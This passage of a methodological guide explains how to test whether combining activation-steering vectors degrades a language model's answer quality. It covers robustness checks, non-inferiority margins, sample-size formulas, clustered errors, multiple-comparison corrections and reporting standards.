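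In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that two steering methods with equal trait scores had very different effects on unrelated tasks. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward refusal with contrastive activation addition and with ITI, which takes its direction from a trained classifier. Both methods raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. But average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks rose by 1.5 points with contrastive activation addition and fell by 11.3 points with ITI. Because the trait scores were equal, this is close to a trait-matched comparison, and the difference looks like damage from ITI. The average hides some of that damage because accuracy with ITI fell by 18 points on the reading test RACE but rose by one point on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

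Some tasks should have answers that a program can check, such as a refund calculation or a function with hidden tests. Such tasks matter especially for a concise model, which may make mistakes by skipping steps. The tasks should also vary in difficulty. Kaplan found that storing Qwen's weights at 3-bit precision lowered the rating by only 0.09 points on simple arithmetic problems but by 1.11 on hard problems with checkable answers.

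The tests must include conversations of several turns because earlier studies found that repetition builds up over time. The company could write 40 conversations of ten user messages each, and score the first, fifth and tenth replies for relevance, repetition and whether the model still follows instructions given at the start. The user messages should make sense whatever the model replies, so that every condition can receive the same ones. A simulated user would be more realistic, but it would respond to the steered replies, so the user messages would also differ between conditions.

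If replies deteriorate, the evaluator can find out why by having the steered model continue a conversation from the unsteered model, and vice versa. Poor replies from the unsteered model suggest that the earlier steered text is causing the problem, while poor replies from the steered model suggest that the vectors are.

### A clean result that didn't hold

Ding and colleagues also tested whether steering keeps working when the context changes. They used separate calibration data to choose one strength for each method, then kept it fixed. A method passed their quality test if average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell by no more than 2 points. It passed their robustness test if its trait score stayed at or above 80% of its original value in every changed condition.

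Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat passed the quality test but failed the robustness test. The table shows the average probability of the target answer when the researchers steered the model toward refusal.

| Condition | Trait score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.77 | – |
| Vector built from 10% of the examples | 0.80 | 104% |
| Instructions assigning a role or scenario | 0.80 | 104% |
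| Options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 0.79 | 103% |
| Questions translated into Chinese | 0.72 | 94% |
| Instructions to take a particular side | 0.63 | 82% |
| Questions encoded in Base64 | 0.51 | 66% |

The average share is 92%, but the steered model did no better than guessing between two options when the questions were in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

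This result is a useful warning about testing in a single setting, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the method had already failed a separate test of control on the original questions, as had every other combination of model and method in this comparison. The robustness test also doesn't show whether answer quality fell, because it measures only the trait.

A larger problem is that Ding and colleagues don't report unsteered scores under the changed conditions. The model may not have been able to read Base64, in which case we can't learn anything about steering from that result. Without the Base64 condition, the lowest share would have been 82%, and the method would have passed.

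The 80% threshold is also hard to interpret. The unsteered model scored 0.65 on the original questions, which is 84% of 0.77, so steering could lose its entire effect and still pass. On Gemma 7B, contrastive activation addition passed with a Base64 score of only 0.48 because its original score was 0.58, and guessing would keep more than 80% of that.

The company should therefore repeat its tests of the unsteered model, each vector alone and both together under every change it expects in use, which might include its real system prompt, a second language, a long document and an angry customer. It needs the unsteered scores to tell whether the loss from steering grows under these changes.

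If the model can reason before answering, the company should also test it with reasoning on and off. In a later paper on fine-tuning, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on they hardly changed, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. Steering might not have the same effect, but the result shows that a model can pass in its default mode and fail when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

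### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often conclude that steering preserved quality when the loss is not statistically significant. But a small or noisy test can produce that result even when the loss is large. In a very large test, even a trivial loss can be statistically significant.

The company should instead decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* defines it as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable given a new treatment's other benefits, such as lower cost. Here, the benefits are warmth and concision. Suppose the company chooses a margin of 3 points. The pair passes if

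**measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −3**

The left side is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. If the true loss were exactly 3 points, the pair would wrongly pass about 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to three invented results, assuming the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20.

| Prompts | Measured change | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Quality preserved? |
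|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −4 | −10.0 to 2.0 | No | Not shown |
| 275 | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | −1 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The loss isn't statistically significant with 30 prompts, but it could be as large as 10 points. After testing 2,000 prompts, the company can be confident that quality fell, but by less than the margin.

The test is one-sided because the company has no reason to reject steering that improves the answers. Kaplan used a two-sided test, called an equivalence test, which requires any change to be small in both directions. An equivalence test suits someone who wants a cheaper copy of the same model, but steering toward warmth may improve some answers.

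### Choosing the margin

There is no standard way to choose a margin. According to *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, medical researchers have not agreed on a method either. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of published trials, found that nearly all trials stated a margin but only about half justified its size.

One option is to base the margin on how much human raters disagree, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does when testing whether a language model can replace a human annotator. This ties the margin to differences that people already tolerate, but careless raters disagree more, so poor ratings would make the test easier to pass. For the support assistant, it makes more sense to base the margin on the practical effect of a loss in quality. A 3-point drop in how polished the answers sound may not matter, but a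 3-point drop in correct refund calculations means three more customers in every hundred get the wrong amount. The company therefore needs a separate margin for each kind of quality.

Researchers who set a margin after seeing the results should say so. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use tools, reports that its effects fell within 7 points either way. It also reports that a reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were known, and it labels the analysis exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support instead of choosing one, so readers can decide whether a loss of that size would matter to them.

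### How many prompts the test needs

The necessary number of prompts depends on the margin, the noise and the true loss. Miller gives a formula for detecting a difference between two models. Adapted to a one-sided test with a margin, it becomes:

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × SD² / (margin − true loss)²**

The value 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly passing a pair at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing one that should pass. With a standard deviation of 20, a margin of 3 and no true loss, n = 6.18 × 400 / 9, or about 275 prompts.

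The number of prompts needed rises quickly if steering does some harm. With a true loss of 1 point, the company would need about 620 prompts, and with 2 points about 2,470. The half-strength pair in the invented example lost 2 points. With 275 prompts, the interval around that loss would run from −4.0 to 0.0. The company couldn't yet claim that this pair preserved quality, even though its measured loss was below the margin, because the interval includes losses larger than the margin.

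The interaction is the effect of adding the concision vector to a warm model minus the effect of adding it to an unsteered one. Estimating it takes more data because it combines four scores. If the two effects vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 20, the variance doubles and the same precision requires about 550 prompts. If they have a correlation of 0.5, because concision hurts the same prompts in both models, 275 are enough again. With 275 prompts and independent effects, the interaction of −3 in the example would have a 90% interval from −5.8 to −0.2, so it could be anything from trivial to half of the total loss.

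Tasks that are simply right or wrong are noisier. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 15% of questions, with equal numbers getting better and worse. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points, and a margin of 3 points requires about 1,030 questions. For detecting a loss on such tasks, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed:

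**test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)**

If b = 30 answers went from right to wrong and c = 15 went from wrong to right, the statistic is 225/45 = 5. This exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, so the loss in accuracy is significant. A non-significant result would not show that accuracy was preserved.

### Prompts that are not independent

These calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Five paraphrases of one question don't provide five separate pieces of evidence, because a model that does badly on one will probably do badly on the others. Suppose the company reaches 275 prompts by writing five versions of each of 55 questions, and the differences for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The set then provides about as much evidence as 92 independent prompts.

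Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In the fine-tuning study, Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and accounted for the grouping by resampling whole questions. The turns of a conversation also form a group, so 40 conversations of ten turns provide much less evidence than 400 separate prompts.

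Sampling several answers to the same prompt can still reduce noise if the evaluator averages their scores first. In Miller's example of a right-or-wrong test, sampling two answers per question reduced the variance by a third, and sampling four reduced it by half. A more consistent judge would help less. In Kaplan's tests, the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8–12% of the variance in paired scores, and most of the rest came from differences between prompts and between the model's answers.

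The same judge must score every condition. Kaplan had a second model rate some of the answers, and it ranked them much as the first had but scored them 0.36 points lower on average. That difference is larger than Kaplan's margin of 0.3, so using one judge for steered answers and another for unsteered ones could have determined the result.

The company will probably require the pair of interventions to pass on several measures, such as relevance, accuracy and instruction following. If a harmless pair had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent measures, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% would raise the chance of passing all four to 81%, but the number of prompts needed would rise from about 275 to 480.

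### Choosing among 45 pairs

A company with ten interventions has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Testing every pair once is practical. Testing the pairs and the single interventions on 275 prompts, with two unsteered runs, requires about 15,700 answers. Testing each intervention at both half and full strength raises this to about 55,600, less than half of the 128,000 answers per model that Ong and colleagues generated for their cross-effect matrix.

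Tests that involve long conversations, large models or human ratings are harder to repeat 45 times. So the company should run a quick automatic test on as many pairs as it can, then study a smaller number closely.

The company should first test any combination it plans to deploy. If four interventions will always run together, it should test all four at once, because results for pairs can't rule out a problem that appears only with three or more. It should then test pairs of interventions that each reduced the same kind of quality when tested alone, such as two vectors that both make the model leave out steps. Pairs that make conflicting demands or produce a large total shift are also early priorities. A forecast of side effects can suggest more pairs to test, but a low cosine similarity is not a good reason to skip one.

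The company should also test some of the remaining pairs at random, to check for harmful pairs it didn't prioritize. Suppose it picks 15 pairs by these rules and tests 10 of the other 30 at random. Even if all 10 pass, several of the 20 untested pairs could be harmful. If 6 of the 30 were harmful, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about 6.5% of the time.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If none of the 45 pairs had an interaction, testing each at the 5% significance level would flag about two of them on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90% if the tests were independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers two corrections for comparisons between models, and both would work here. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged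 results. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for deciding which pairs to study further, because missing a harmful pair is usually worse than retesting a harmless one. Each flagged pair then needs retesting on new prompts.

### When to bring in human raters

Before the main test, people should rate a small sample of answers to check the model judge. The sample should include warm and concise answers from the prompted model, since the judge may wrongly penalize either trait. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a judge is good enough by measuring how well a panel of annotators agrees, replacing one of them with the model, and checking that agreement doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items were enough for a judge better than the annotators to pass reliably. When the paper also limited how much agreement could rise, such judges passed only 3.0% of the time instead of 98.4%, so the one-sided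 version, which limits only a drop in agreement, is the right one here.

Human ratings are also worth collecting when the result is close to the margin, when the judge's scores conflict with results on the checkable tasks, or when the judge and a second model rank the conditions differently. A support assistant needs them before launch in any case, because customers decide whether a short, friendly reply feels helpful.

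This final round can be much smaller than the automatic test. Raters need to see only the unsteered answers, the answers with both vectors and the prompted answers, without knowing which is which. Ideally, the raters have the kind of problem the assistant will handle. They also need the correct answer beside each factual reply, because earlier studies suggest that readers easily miss errors and omissions in fluent text.

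### What to report

A report on combined interventions should disclose:

- the model, how the researchers built each vector, and the layers, token positions and strengths they used, with the length of the total shift relative to the activations
- which prompts they used for building, tuning and testing, and which of the test prompts are related
- trait and quality scores for every condition, including each intervention alone, separately for each kind of task
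- the interaction with its confidence interval, and whether the prediction added or multiplied the separate effects
- the margin for each kind of quality, the reason for it, and whether they set it before seeing the results
- the judge's model and instructions, and how well its scores agreed with people's
- every combination they tried, including those that failed, and how they chose them
- examples of the worst answers as well as typical ones
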